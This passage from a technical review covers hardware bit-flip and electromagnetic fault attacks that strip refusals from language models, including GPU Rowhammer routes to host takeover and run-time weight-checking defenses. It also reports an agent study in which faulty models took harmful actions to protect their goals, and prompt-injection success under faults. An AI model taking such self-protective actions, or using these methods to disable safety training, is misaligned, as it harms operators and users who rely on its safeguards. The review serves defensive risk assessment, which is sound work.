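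One flip was enough in all seven models the paper tested in bfloat16, which had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 68% to 0% on MMLU. The search found 52 flips that could each bring this model below the 25% expected from guessing. The number of such flips had no clear relation to a model's size.

An accuracy of zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers, because always choosing the same letter would get about a quarter of the questions right. The flip found with MMLU questions also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to zero on GSM8K and on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and from 79% to 32% on easy science questions.

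General ability looks more fragile than refusal if we count only the number of flips. But the comparison is biased toward that result, because SBFA could do any damage, while PrisonBreak had to keep the model working. A fairer comparison is with attacks that change one behavior and try to preserve the rest. Guo and colleagues planted two false answers with 3 to 14 flips. Two other attacks targeted Llama 3.2 3B. Yan, Wang and colleagues slanted its opinion of two soft drink brands with 12 flips, and Zahran and colleagues removed most of its refusals with 9 to 25.

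A similar number of bit flips changed refusal and an opinion about soft drinks, even though preference training usually covers refusals at length and few developers would train a model specifically to be neutral about Coca-Cola and Pepsi. These results give no reason to think that refusal is unusually easy to change. They come from different searches with different definitions of success, so they can't show that the two are exactly as easy to change as each other.

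SBFA also casts some doubt on the idea that the down-projections have a special role in safety. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the destructive flips were in the down-projection of one early block. When the search excluded that matrix, it found 18 other destructive flips, mostly in the down-projection of the block before it. *Not All Errors Are Equal*, from June 2026, describes a similar weakness under random faults. Faults in the last block's down-projection lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 7 to 10 points in three models, more than faults in any other part of the block. The paper attributes this to the matrix turning a long list of numbers into a shorter one, which concentrates the error.

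Karamat and Chamon excluded weights that were important for ordinary answers, which should remove some of this general effect. But without a comparison against other weights in the same matrices, it isn't clear how much of their result is specific to safety.

### What random faults do

Everything so far concerns flips that somebody chose. Whether ordinary hardware faults also endanger safety training is a separate question, and the available studies measure other things more often than refusals. (Horvath and colleagues also simulated random faults in *FATCAT*.)

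In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipping one random bit per run lowered accuracy, averaged over three models, by at most about 5 percentage points on any of 13 tasks. Phi-3.5-mini scored 65.5% on average without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit in a weight, and 61.9% with two flipped bits in the same weight. These averages don't show how much the effect depends on which bit flips. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on BoolQ was 62.8% when the faults hit the top exponent bit of a float16 value, and above 80% when they hit any other bit position.

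*Rotated Robustness* (2026), a paper on defending models against bit flips, also reports rare but severe failures in 500 trials on a small language model with 125 million INT8 weights. Each trial flipped bits at a rate of 3 in 10,000, which could mean as many as 300,000 flips. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 trials its perplexity rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. The researchers traced some of the failures to individual bits that could each cause the damage alone.

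A damaged model's output depends on how many bits have changed. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, gave models competition math problems and programming tasks while flipping random bits in their weights. Most of the corrupted answers at low error rates were fluent but contained faulty reasoning, while at high rates the answers turned into meaningless tokens. For programming, the shift was abrupt once the rate passed one flipped bit in a billion.

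In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, a flip rate of one bit in a billion would mean about 112 flips at once. Wen and colleagues cite rates of between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 billion for server memory with an error-correcting code, which would give the same model about 0.1 to 1 flipped bits on average. An operator of such hardware is therefore more likely to see an occasional wrong answer than a collapse, although one flipped bit can be enough to make the model collapse.

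The study closest to safety is *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (October 2026). Rubey, Coalson and colleagues ran agents 6,814 times using three models with 27 to 30 billion weights, and more than 4,300 of those runs had a fault. For each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, because common error-correcting codes would repair a single flip.

Their security test was AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and hopes that the agent will follow them. Random faults hardly affected how often this worked:

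| Model | Injection success without faults | With random faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |

But there was again an exception to the average. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had caused an injection to succeed against Qwen3.6 and repeated the whole benchmark with it. The injection success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The agent completed about as many of its tasks with the fault (58.0%) as without it (56.0%). A random fault can therefore make a model less secure without any obvious loss of ability.

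This fault was chosen because it had already caused a failure, so an operator can't use the result to estimate how common such faults are. Choosing the worst of many random faults is a crude version of an attacker's search. Resisting injected instructions is also different from refusing harmful requests, and a model could get worse at the first without getting worse at the second.

The agents also faced scenarios in which they could take a harmful action to protect their own goals or position. With faults, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% in Qwen3.6 and fell slightly in the other two models. All the fault-free rates are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that each model may have had as few as 18 fault-free runs. With so few runs, a difference of 9 percentage points could easily arise by chance. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate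 the effects of faults from the normal variation between runs.

### What a fair comparison would need

"Safety training is fragile" can mean that an attacker can defeat it by searching for the most damaging bits to flip, that accidental faults can defeat it, or that it fails more easily than the model's other abilities. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

PrisonBreak worked on all ten models, and Zahran and colleagues got similar results with their own search. This is enough to conclude that the safety training in these models doesn't withstand an attacker who knows the weights and can flip chosen bits.

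These attacks don't show that accidental bit flips would have the same effect. The probability that one random flip in Llama 2 7B lands on any of the 25 bits PrisonBreak used is about 1 in 4.5 billion. Other sets of bits would also work, so the true risk is higher, but a random fault is still far more likely to do nothing or to damage the model's reasoning. The agent experiment doesn't rule out a rare fault that weakens only safety. To estimate how rare such faults are, researchers would need to inject many thousands of random faults, test refusals and ordinary ability after each one, and report the results for each fault instead of an average.

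Nobody can yet say whether refusal is more fragile than other abilities. An experiment to test this would have to attack several behaviors using the same model, the same search and the same limit on side effects. One target would be refusing harmful requests, and others could be doing long division, answering in the language of the question, or declining to guess when a document doesn't contain the answer. The last is an especially useful comparison because, like refusal, it is a learned habit of holding back, but it has little to do with harm.

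Each target behavior would need its own measure of success, set so that an intact model scores about equally well on all of them. Researchers would then count the flips needed to reduce each score by the same proportion, and repeat the search several times using different examples to guide it. If refusal consistently failed after fewer flips than the other behaviors, that would be good evidence of a weakness in safety training. If all the behaviors failed after about the same number, the weakness would lie in how language models store and combine their weights, and better safety training alone would be unlikely to remove it.

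The same experiment could settle the question about preference training if it used successive versions of one model, such as those of Tulu 3. A developer who has kept every intermediate version of a model could run it without training anything new. Computing time is the main obstacle. At Coalson's estimate of nine days per search, running five searches for each of four behaviors would take about 180 days on one graphics card, or about nine days on twenty.

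## Deciding whether a deployment is exposed

PrisonBreak's search finds bits that, if flipped, would remove a model's refusals. Whether anyone can flip them in a particular deployment depends on four conditions.

The attacker needs a way to cause faults in the machine that runs the model. Rowhammer requires running a program on the same graphics card or computer, and electromagnetic pulses require holding a coil close to the chip. Sending prompts causes neither kind of fault.

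The targeted weights also have to be stored where the faults occur. Rowhammer flips only weak cells, and a resistant card may have very few, so the attacker has to influence which data is stored in them. A pulse is less selective, but it has to occur while the targeted part of the model is passing through the memory.

The attacker has to know which flips to make, which for PrisonBreak requires the victim's weights or those of a closely related model.

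Finally, the attack has to finish before someone reloads the weights from disk, with enough time left for the attacker to benefit.

The attack fails if an operator can reliably rule out any one of these conditions. The first is usually the easiest to check, because operators tend to know who can run programs on a card or touch a device. Attacks published in 2026 have made it much riskier to rely on ruling out the second or third.

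### PrisonBreak on a real graphics card

*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on a graphics card, Nvidia's A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. GDDR6 is harder to hammer than main memory because each access takes up to four times as long and the hardware refreshes the cells more often. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*, one flip was still enough to cut a machine-learning model's accuracy from 80% to 1%, though the attack only degraded the model.

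Coalson and colleagues then used the same kind of card to remove refusals. They limited their search to flips that the card's ten known weak cells could produce. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiment, in which the search could choose any bit.

| Model | Flips on the card | Attack success on the card | Attack success, any bit | Accuracy change on the card (points) | Accuracy change, any bit (points) |
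|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 19 | 91.2% | 94.3% | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20 | 77.4% | 85.5% | −2.8 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 | 70.4% | 86.8% | −6.0 | +0.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 20 | 81.1% | 86.8% | −2.7 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24 | 69.2% | 93.1% | −2.4 | −1.0 |

The attack needed about 22 flips on average and made the five models answer 78% of the harmful requests, compared with 89% when it could flip any bit. Restricting it to real weak cells also more than doubled the damage to the five models' other abilities, from an average loss of 1.5 points in the earlier experiment to 3.3 points on the card. The paper instead compares the 3.3 points with the average loss of 2.3 points across all ten models in the earlier experiment.

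This is probably because the search used only two of the ten cells, both of which flip the top exponent bit. When the search was unrestricted, it had mostly selected the bit just below the top one, which does less damage.

Two cells could produce up to 25 flips because the model moved out of the card's memory and back between flips, which put different weights on the same cells. This requires a service that swaps idle models into the computer's main memory to make room for other work. Swapping doesn't repair a flipped weight, because the altered weight is copied out and back with the rest of the model.

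The experiment also assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and takes turns with the victim on the same card, where the attacker can run ordinary programs but has no special privileges. It assumes that the victim's software manages memory in a way the attacker can predict, and that error correction is off. Coalson and colleagues say turning it off is common because error correction can take up 6% of the memory and slow the card by 10%.

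Weak memory cells differ from one GPU to another, so flips chosen for one GPU may be impossible on another. An attacker renting time in a large cloud would have to find a GPU's weak cells, search for useful flips, which can take days, and then share that same GPU with the victim. In an office with a single shared workstation, the attacker and victim would already be using the same GPU.

Coalson and colleagues tested the attack only on a graphics card with GDDR6 memory. They expect it to be easier against models that run from a computer's main memory, which often has far more weak cells.

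### From flipped weights to control of the machine

PrisonBreak flips bits in the model's weights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead corrupts the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of the memory each program may use. An ordinary program that corrupted its own page table gained permission to read and change all of an A6000's memory.

They used this access to steal cryptographic keys and copy a language model's weights. In another test, they changed a single branch in Nvidia's math library, which cut the accuracy of image and other models from as much as 80% to zero without changing any weights. They also used the card to corrupt its driver's data. The driver runs with high privileges on the host computer, so this gave them full control of the host.

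That last step worked even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can access. Two other research teams also took over a host from Nvidia cards, but their attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

An attacker with this much control no longer needs PrisonBreak. The attacker uses a bit flip to gain access, but can then write to the memory like any other program. Instead of making only 25 changes, the attacker can load a different model or apply Ortho's edit to billions of weights, which removes most refusals and reduces accuracy less. The attacker also doesn't have to place the weights on weak memory cells, and doesn't need to know their values in advance because they can be read from the card.

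The number of flips needed to remove refusals is a poor measure of risk for an operator with such a card, because the same access exposes customer data, other programs and possibly the whole computer. PrisonBreak's method remains relevant where an attacker can cause faults but can't turn them into general access to the memory.

GPUBreach, like PrisonBreak, assumes that error correction is off. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that Nvidia recommended switching error correction on after GPUHammer. Switching it on was enough to stop both GPUHammer and GPUBreach.

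### What GPUThor changed

In August 2026, GPUThor showed that error correction alone is not enough to protect graphics cards from bit-flip attacks. Lin and colleagues produced 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards (see The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*). The attack worked on four Ampere-generation Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. A complete takeover took 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method. Error correction was presumably off for this comparison, since GPUHammer's method fails when it is on.

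With error correction on, the researchers recorded 387 two-bit errors, which the hardware couldn't repair, and two three-bit errors, which it silently miscorrected. They also took over the host. The Next Web reports this for all four cards, while the headline in The Hacker News (2026) mentions only the A6000.

These counts suggest that PrisonBreak would have great difficulty when error correction is on. The hardware repairs the single-bit flips that PrisonBreak relies on. According to NVIDIA's guide to memory errors, the driver ends the affected program after an error that can't be repaired. If that program is the model server, it has to reload the weights, which erases all the flips made so far. A silent three-bit error does survive, but it alters several neighboring bits at once, and PrisonBreak would need about 20 well-chosen changes, far more than two such errors would provide.

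The attack is also easy to notice. On an A6000 with error correction, it forced a reset about every two hours, which ended every job on the card, and within a day the card reported itself as defective. These disruptions would make it very hard to change a model's behavior slowly without being noticed. They matter much less to an attacker who wants to take over the host, because the attacker needs to succeed only once before a reset.

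Nvidia updated its advice in response, and OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, passed it on to its members in August. Nvidia recommends turning on both error correction and the IOMMU. It also advises operators to review who shares each card and to monitor corrected and uncorrected memory errors, unexpected resets and cases where the card replaces a faulty row of memory. Updating the driver doesn't fully solve the problem.

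According to Nvidia, a properly configured IOMMU can block GPUThor's route to the host or at least limit it substantially. That is a good reason to turn it on, but GPUBreach got past an active IOMMU. The IOMMU also doesn't protect the weights, because it guards the computer's main memory and the weights are on the card. According to The Next Web, the GPUThor researchers go further than Nvidia and advise against sharing a card between customers who don't trust each other. They would treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress.

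### Data-center accelerators

Large models usually run on data-center accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips mounted next to the processor. No one has published a demonstration of Rowhammer flips in the HBM of an Nvidia accelerator. Lin, Yan and colleagues gave this as one reason for leaving such hardware out of their study. After GPUThor, Nvidia said that the same access patterns caused no flips in HBM2e, a generation of HBM, and The Next Web reports that the researchers found none in HBM either.

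These negative results don't prove that HBM is immune. GPUThor's patterns were designed around the defenses in GDDR6, and HBM may need different ones. A low count can also be misleading. Coalson and colleagues found only ten weak cells on their A6000 in 2025, and a better method later produced thousands of times as many flips on the same family of cards.

It is unclear whether the A100, an older accelerator with HBM, is vulnerable. The Next Web cites a BleepingComputer report that the GPUThor paper describes privilege escalation as possible on this card, which uses the same class of error correction. This account is third-hand, nobody has shown the attack on the card, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the lack of flips. It shouldn't count as evidence that data-center accelerators are vulnerable.

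An operator should check the memory type instead of relying on the product category. Nvidia sells the A10 for data centers, for example, but the card has GDDR6 memory. OSG warned its members about the A10 but noted that Nvidia has not confirmed it as vulnerable.

### Electromagnetic pulses on small devices

Rowhammer requires a program on the victim's hardware. *FATCAT*, published by Horvath and colleagues in November 2026, describes an attack that requires physical access to the device but no program on it. They tested it on two Nvidia Jetson boards, the small Orin Nano and the more powerful AGX Thor, which are computers for robots and similar machines. The attacker opens the device, removes the heat sink, cools the chip by other means and holds a coil over it. The main experiments used laboratory equipment. A setup costing less than $1,000 also caused faults on the Orin Nano, though they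 don't report using it to remove refusals.

The paper assumes a device that starts only approved software, protects the model file on its disk and encrypts its memory. It also assumes that the attacker can send requests and restart the device but can't log in, and that no separate filter checks the model's answers.

Memory encryption does not prevent the attack, because the Jetson boards don't check whether the encrypted data has changed. If a pulse alters any part of an encrypted 16-byte block, the whole block turns into random values when the chip decrypts it. With 16-bit weights, that corrupts eight weights at once. A FATCAT attacker can therefore choose roughly which part of the model to hit, but not which bits to flip, whereas PrisonBreak relies on flipping specific bits.

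### The fault that stays until the next reload

The most worrying result for a deployed device is a persistent fault on the AGX Thor. The board converted the weights to FP8 while loading them, with one scale factor for each matrix. A pulse during this conversion corrupted the weights from which the board calculated the scale, and in Gemma 3 1B the scale rose from less than 0.001 to 10²² or more. Ordinary weights round to zero with a scale that large, so the matrix contributed nothing to the model's answers.

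Horvath and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with about a billion weights, on 100 harmful requests. They used two other language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, to sort the answers into refusals, unsafe answers and others, such as vague or garbled text. For each tested model, the table shows the target that gave the attacker the best result, with DeepSeek's count first and GLM's second.

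| Model | Refusals | Unsafe answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, intact | 98 / 95 | 2 / 5 | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, after the fault | 23–35 / 34–45 | 32–38 / 29–38 | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, intact | 93 / 91 | 5 / 8 | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, after the fault | 47 / 52 | 50 / 46 | 39.0% |

The ranges for Llama arise because the same fault produced one of three sets of answers, depending on how the board had started up.

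A single pulse can cut refusals by about half or more, but the number of unsafe answers is a better measure of the harm. Llama stopped refusing about 60 or 70 requests but gave unsafe answers to only about half of those. Its attack success rate would be roughly 35% by PrisonBreak's measure.

The choice of target also matters. Another fault left Gemma with only 32 refusals by DeepSeek's count, but it lowered the model's MMLU accuracy to 28.1%, barely above guessing. A third left 76 refusals. The MMLU scores are limited evidence that the model remained useful, because the test only checked which of four letters the model gave the highest probability and didn't require it to write anything.

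The researchers had also simulated these faults by setting the same matrices to zero in software. For Gemma, 11 of 12 real faults produced at least 98 of 100 answers identical to those in the simulation. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore choose a target in advance and predict the outcome fairly well.

It is less clear how easily someone could do this outside a laboratory. To save time, the researchers repeatedly reloaded the weights on a running board. A real attacker would have to corrupt the weights as the device starts and restart it after every failed attempt, which can take minutes. The result also depends on the number format. When the weights stayed in bfloat16, every successful corruption of Llama ruined the model, while 70% of those in Gemma cleanly removed the target matrix, because Gemma has an extra normalization step that turns an overflowing result into zero.

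### Faults that affect one request

Horvath and colleagues also aimed pulses at the models while the models were processing a request. Most of the resulting faults were transient, so the attacker had to send the request repeatedly, with a new pulse each time. The table gives the share of the 100 requests that led at least once to an answer DeepSeek judged unsafe.

| Model | Board | Within 15 attempts | Within 50 attempts |
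|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Orin Nano | 40% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AGX Thor | 15% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Orin Nano | 39% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 1B | AGX Thor | 28% | 40% |

These figures aren't comparable with PrisonBreak's success rates, which count one answer per request. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 40% within 15 attempts would mean about 3% per attempt. But repeating a request without the pulses wouldn't have produced unsafe answers, because the models always chose the most likely token and would have given the same refusal each time.

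A fault induced with an electromagnetic coil benefits only the person using the coil, so for an operator it is closer to a malicious prompt than to the PrisonBreak attack.

Separate simulations tested how much the number format matters when one 16-byte block turns into random values. In bfloat16, about 3% of randomly placed faults in Llama and 13% to 14% in Gemma added at least ten unsafe answers per 100 requests. None of the 200 faults sampled for each model did so in FP8, INT8, INT4 or NVFP4. But 23% to 63% of faults placed in the scale factors of Gemma's feed-forward parts had this effect in every format, except when the fault was in NVFP4's group scales. In Llama, the share never exceeded 15%.

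This supports the view that quantized weights are well protected only while their scale factors are intact. It provides little evidence about accidental faults, because a random block of 16 bytes is a much larger disturbance than one flipped bit.

The simulations also underestimated the real attack in at least one case. On the Orin Nano, pulses made Llama give unsafe answers to 97 requests, whereas the 36 simulated faults that the judges examined in the same format produced unsafe answers to about 80 requests combined. Some pulses probably corrupted more than one block.

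### A robot arm

In *FATCAT*'s last experiment, an Orin Nano controlled a small robot arm using SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. The arm's task was to put a red cube in a box.

Pulses during operation usually did little or produced invalid numbers. At most 7% led to an ordinary-looking plan that differed noticeably from the correct one, and fewer than 1% led to a very large change. But those rare changes were dangerous. In one filmed episode, the arm reared up and lunged toward a hand in its workspace, then returned to normal within about two seconds.

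A fault during start-up lasted until someone shut the robot down. Horvath and colleagues sent a pulse during 163 start-ups and corrupted the weights in 17% of them. Of the corrupted models, about a third, or roughly nine, planned erratic movements of more than 100 degrees, and another 59% produced invalid numbers. The standard software stops the arm when it gets invalid numbers, but the researchers had changed it to continue with the previous plan, so an unmodified robot would have stopped more often.

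SmolVLA had no refusal training in this experiment, and the attacker didn't choose where the arm would go. The result is evidence that hardware faults can make a robot dangerous, whether or not its model has had safety training.

### What an attacker gains by removing refusals

All ten models tested in PrisonBreak are free to download, and anyone can run an altered copy at home. A successful attack on these models therefore makes hardly any new harmful information available.

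An attack is worth the trouble only if the victim's copy of the model has something that the attacker's copy lacks, such as other users. If a school runs an open model as a homework helper, an altered copy might give harmful answers to children who would never have looked for a model without refusals. The victim's copy may also be able to move a robot or send messages from a company's account. Or the attacker may want to embarrass the operator.

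Nobody outside the company can run an altered copy of a proprietary model, so removing its refusals would give an attacker something new, especially if the model is more capable than any open one. But the attacker would normally not have the weights needed to choose which bits to flip. The easiest models to attack are therefore mostly those where losing refusals matters least.

A model with private weights can still be exposed in some cases. PrisonBreak's transfer tests showed that flips found in a public model sometimes work on a private model fine-tuned from it. An attacker who gains GPUBreach's level of access can read proprietary weights directly from the card. But that attacker could also copy the model and remove its refusals elsewhere, so the theft would be a bigger problem than bit flips in the deployed copy. An attacker with physical access to a device could search a proprietary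 model for a suitable target by trial and error. Horvath and colleagues think this search would be necessary, but they did not test it.

### Three deployments

A research group runs an open model on an A6000 workstation card that students and visitors also use for their own programs. This deployment is exposed if error correction is off. The hardware is suitable for PrisonBreak, but that attack would also need memory swapping and predictable memory management. GPUBreach doesn't depend on where the model's weights are in memory, and it gives the attacker much more than PrisonBreak does.

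Turning on error correction would stop both attacks as demonstrated. GPUThor could still crash the card or take over the host, but the group would probably notice the errors and resets. Moving the model to a card that only trusted people can use would be safer. Reloading the weights every night would remove any flips in them, but it would not help against someone who already controls the computer.

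The same reasoning applies to a card with a single user who runs untrusted code, such as a package downloaded from the internet. But if the package runs under the same account as the model server, it may not need Rowhammer, because it can probably change the model file directly.

If a company serves a model from a dedicated data-center server, on accelerators with HBM and error correction, and customers can only send prompts, then on current evidence the deployment is not exposed to a bit-flip attack on refusals. Customers can't run programs on the accelerators, and nobody has shown Rowhammer flips in the accelerators' memory. Making the weights public or running the server for months between reloads makes little difference.

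That assessment would change if the company rented out spare capacity on the same accelerators and someone then demonstrated flips in HBM. It would also change if the server used GDDR6. An employee with administrator rights is still a risk, but could replace the model directly. For this company, ordinary access control deserves more attention than bit flips, and accidental faults are a more realistic reason to check the weights than an attack.

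Suppose a delivery robot or a robotic arm in a shop runs a small model on a Jetson board. Its exposure depends on whether a stranger or a maintenance worker could open the case and work on the board long enough to carry out an attack like FATCAT. Such an attack is unlikely if the robot is always attended or if opening its case shuts it down. If the robot stands unattended overnight, the operator should take the possibility seriously, even with encrypted memory and a protected disk.

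The attack would still be difficult. *FATCAT* used exposed developer boards and two small language models, so an attacker would have to adapt the method to the robot's hardware and model. Someone who can open the case may also find easier ways to sabotage the robot. But a pulse leaves the files on the disk unchanged, so inspecting the disk would not reveal the attack.

For this robot, dangerous movement is a greater concern than harmful text. Independent limits on speed, force and range of motion would help protect against an erratic plan, whatever its cause. Restarting the robot after any unexplained access would clear a persistent fault, as long as the person who caused it has gone.

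## Checking the weights while the model runs

Restarting a machine reloads the weights, which removes any flips, but an operator who doesn't know about the flips has no particular reason to restart. The usual safeguard against altered weights is a signature on the weight file. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key that nobody else has. Before loading the model, the operator's software recomputes the fingerprint and uses the publisher's public key to confirm that it matches the signed one.

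A match proves that the file was intact when the software read it. The model then runs from a copy in memory for days or months, and a bit flip in that copy doesn't change the file or its signature. Horvath and colleagues point out that two popular serving programs, Ollama and vLLM, don't recheck the weights after loading them into memory.

The weights in memory often can't be checked against the file's fingerprint, because the two copies may contain different bytes. In the attack on the Jetson AGX Thor, for example, the board converted the weights from bfloat16 to FP8 while loading them. The operator therefore needs a reference value computed from the weights in the form the model uses. Computing it right after loading is convenient but risky, because if a pulse damaged the weights during the conversion, the reference would match the damaged weights. It is safer to load the model on a trusted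 machine with the same software and settings, record the reference value there, and compare every later load with it.

### Hashes, checksums and keyed codes

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns any amount of data into 256 bits. Flipping one bit of the data changes about half of those 256, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. An operator who hashes all the weights and gets the expected result can be practically certain that no bit has changed. A single hash for the whole model doesn't show where any damage is, so an operator may prefer to hash the weights in separate blocks. With one-megabyte blocks, Llama 2 7B would need about 13,500 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 430 kilobytes in total.

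A checksum takes less arithmetic. The simplest kind treats a block as a list of 16-bit integers and adds them up. A single flip always changes the sum, but two flips can cancel. Suppose a block contains 5 and 12, which are 0101 and 1100 in binary. Flipping the first bit of each turns them into 13 and 4, and the sum is still 17. Two random flips in a block cancel only if they hit the same bit position and go in opposite directions, which happens about once in 32 times, but an attacker can choose such a pair deliberately. Cyclic redundancy checks, a stronger type of checksum, catch every pair of flips in a block of reasonable size. But their rules are public and simple enough for an attacker to calculate which larger sets of flips would leave the result unchanged.

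PrisonBreak as published would fail against even the plain sum, because its search allows only flips from 0 to 1, and each of these makes the sum larger. An attacker who knows the defense could try to offset the increase by also flipping bits from 1 to 0 where they hardly affect the model. This would have been very difficult on the graphics card that Coalson and colleagues attacked, because only two of its ten known weak cells flipped from 1 to 0, and neither was in the right position to cancel one of the attack's flips.

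A keyed code, such as an HMAC, is a short value computed from the data and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker can't calculate which changes would leave the code the same, and a guess at a 64-bit code succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Secrecy also makes a simple sum safer. If the operator multiplies each integer by its own secret number before adding, the attacker no longer knows which flips cancel out.

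A key also prevents someone who replaces the weights from computing a valid new code for them. This matters only if the attacker can also overwrite the reference values. PrisonBreak only flips bits in the weights, so an ordinary hash such as SHA-256 is enough against it.

### The cost of a full check

Llama 2 7B in float16 takes up about 13.5 gigabytes. The A6000 card reads its memory at up to 768 gigabytes per second, so reading every weight once takes at least

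13.5 / 768 ≈ 0.018 seconds

or 18 milliseconds. A full check moves about as much data as generating one extra token for a single user. If the operator runs it once a minute, it takes up 0.03% of the card's time. Running it after every answer of 200 tokens would add about 0.5%, and running it before every token would roughly halve the speed.

These figures are lower limits because they leave out the time for arithmetic. A keyed sum needs little arithmetic and might run as fast as the memory can supply the weights. SHA-256 needs much more and has to process the data within each block in order, although a graphics card can work on thousands of blocks at once. Running the check on the main processor is slower still. A core that hashes 2 gigabytes per second would take about 7 seconds for the whole model, plus the time to copy it off the card.

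Coalson and colleagues object that methods that monitor a whole model add too much overhead, and that those with less overhead monitor only the weights that matter most for classifying images. The first objection is reasonable if the check has to run with every step of the model, but it is much weaker if the check runs once a minute.

The interval between checks determines how long a flip can do harm. With a check every minute, a flip lasts 30 seconds on average, and at most a minute, before the next check begins. A copy of the model that answers two requests per second can send up to 120 answers in that minute. To avoid this, an operator can hold each answer until the next check has passed, but then users have to wait.

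Repeated full checks can also catch PrisonBreak before it finishes. The attack made about 20 flips one after another on the real card, and a hash computed after the first flip would reveal it while the model still refused most harmful requests. A single electromagnetic pulse does all its damage at once, so a check can detect the resulting persistent fault only afterward.

### Checking some of the blocks

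An operator can save time by checking only part of the model in each round. If each round covers a random tenth of the blocks and 20 blocks are damaged, a round has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing all of them. If only one block is damaged, the chance of missing it is 90%. Several flips may fall in the same block, which leaves fewer damaged blocks to find.

Checking a new random tenth of the blocks each round can take a long time to reach a damaged one. A single damaged block has a roughly even chance of going unchecked for seven rounds and a 1% chance of going unchecked for 44. The operator can do better by putting the blocks in a random order, checking a tenth of them each round, and choosing a new order once every block has been checked. This guarantees that a damaged block is checked within 19 rounds, even if the flip happens just after the block's turn and the block comes last in the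 next order. The attacker still can't predict when the check will happen.

Horvath and colleagues suggest concentrating checks on the parts of the model that matter most for refusal, such as certain down-projection matrices, or checking the weights while the model is idle. Idle time is well suited to a full check. Checking only the parts that matter most for refusal is riskier, because an attacker who knows which matrices the operator checks can search the others for bits to flip. PrisonBreak's flips were most common in the value matrices, and several attacks still worked after researchers had ruled out many of the best bits.

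### RADAR

Run-time checks of this kind are older than the attacks on language models. RADAR, published in 2021 by a group that included Rakin and Fan, protected image classifiers with 8-bit weights against the group's own bit-flip attack. It divided each layer's weights into groups, added up the weights in each group, and stored a two-bit signature derived from each sum. While the classifier ran, RADAR recomputed the signatures and compared them with the stored ones.

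A two-bit signature can be enough because the attack nearly always flipped the top bit of a weight. Such a flip changes the sum by exactly 128, and the signature was designed to change whenever that happens. Two flips in the same group could still cancel. To make this less likely, RADAR formed each group from weights far apart in the layer and used a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract.

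With groups of 512 weights, RADAR's signatures for a language model with 7 billion weights would take up only about 3.4 megabytes. But the signature suits one kind of flip in one number format. PrisonBreak mostly changed exponent bits of float16 numbers, and a quantized language model also has scale factors to protect. An operator who has to read all the weights anyway gains little from such a short signature, since a 64-bit code would catch almost any change.

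### LM-Fix

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, test the model's computations instead of its stored bytes. Before the model goes into service, they run a fixed text through it and record the numbers that come out of the last layer, just before the model chooses its next token. The check then has four steps:

1. The model answers the user's request, and the system holds the answer back.
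2. The model processes the fixed text and produces one token.
3. The system compares the last layer's numbers with the recorded ones.
4. If they are identical, the user gets the answer. If they differ, LM-Fix tries to repair the weights and has the model answer the request again.

The test works because the model uses nearly every weight to process the text, and a change in one layer spreads through the layers after it. A very small change may disappear when the hardware rounds a result. With a longer text, the model multiplies each weight by more distinct values, so a difference has more chances to survive.

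Tahmasivand and colleagues made 500,000 random single flips in each of ten models. The overhead is the extra time when the check follows every answer of up to 200 tokens. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Format | Flips found, 1-token text | Flips found, 200 tokens | Flips found, 1,000 tokens | Overhead, 200 tokens | Overhead, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | float32 | 47.6% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
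| Llama 3.2 3B | FP8 | 8.1% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | INT8 | 34.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | bfloat16 | 14.2% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 3.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | bfloat16 | 18.9% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% | 17.0% |
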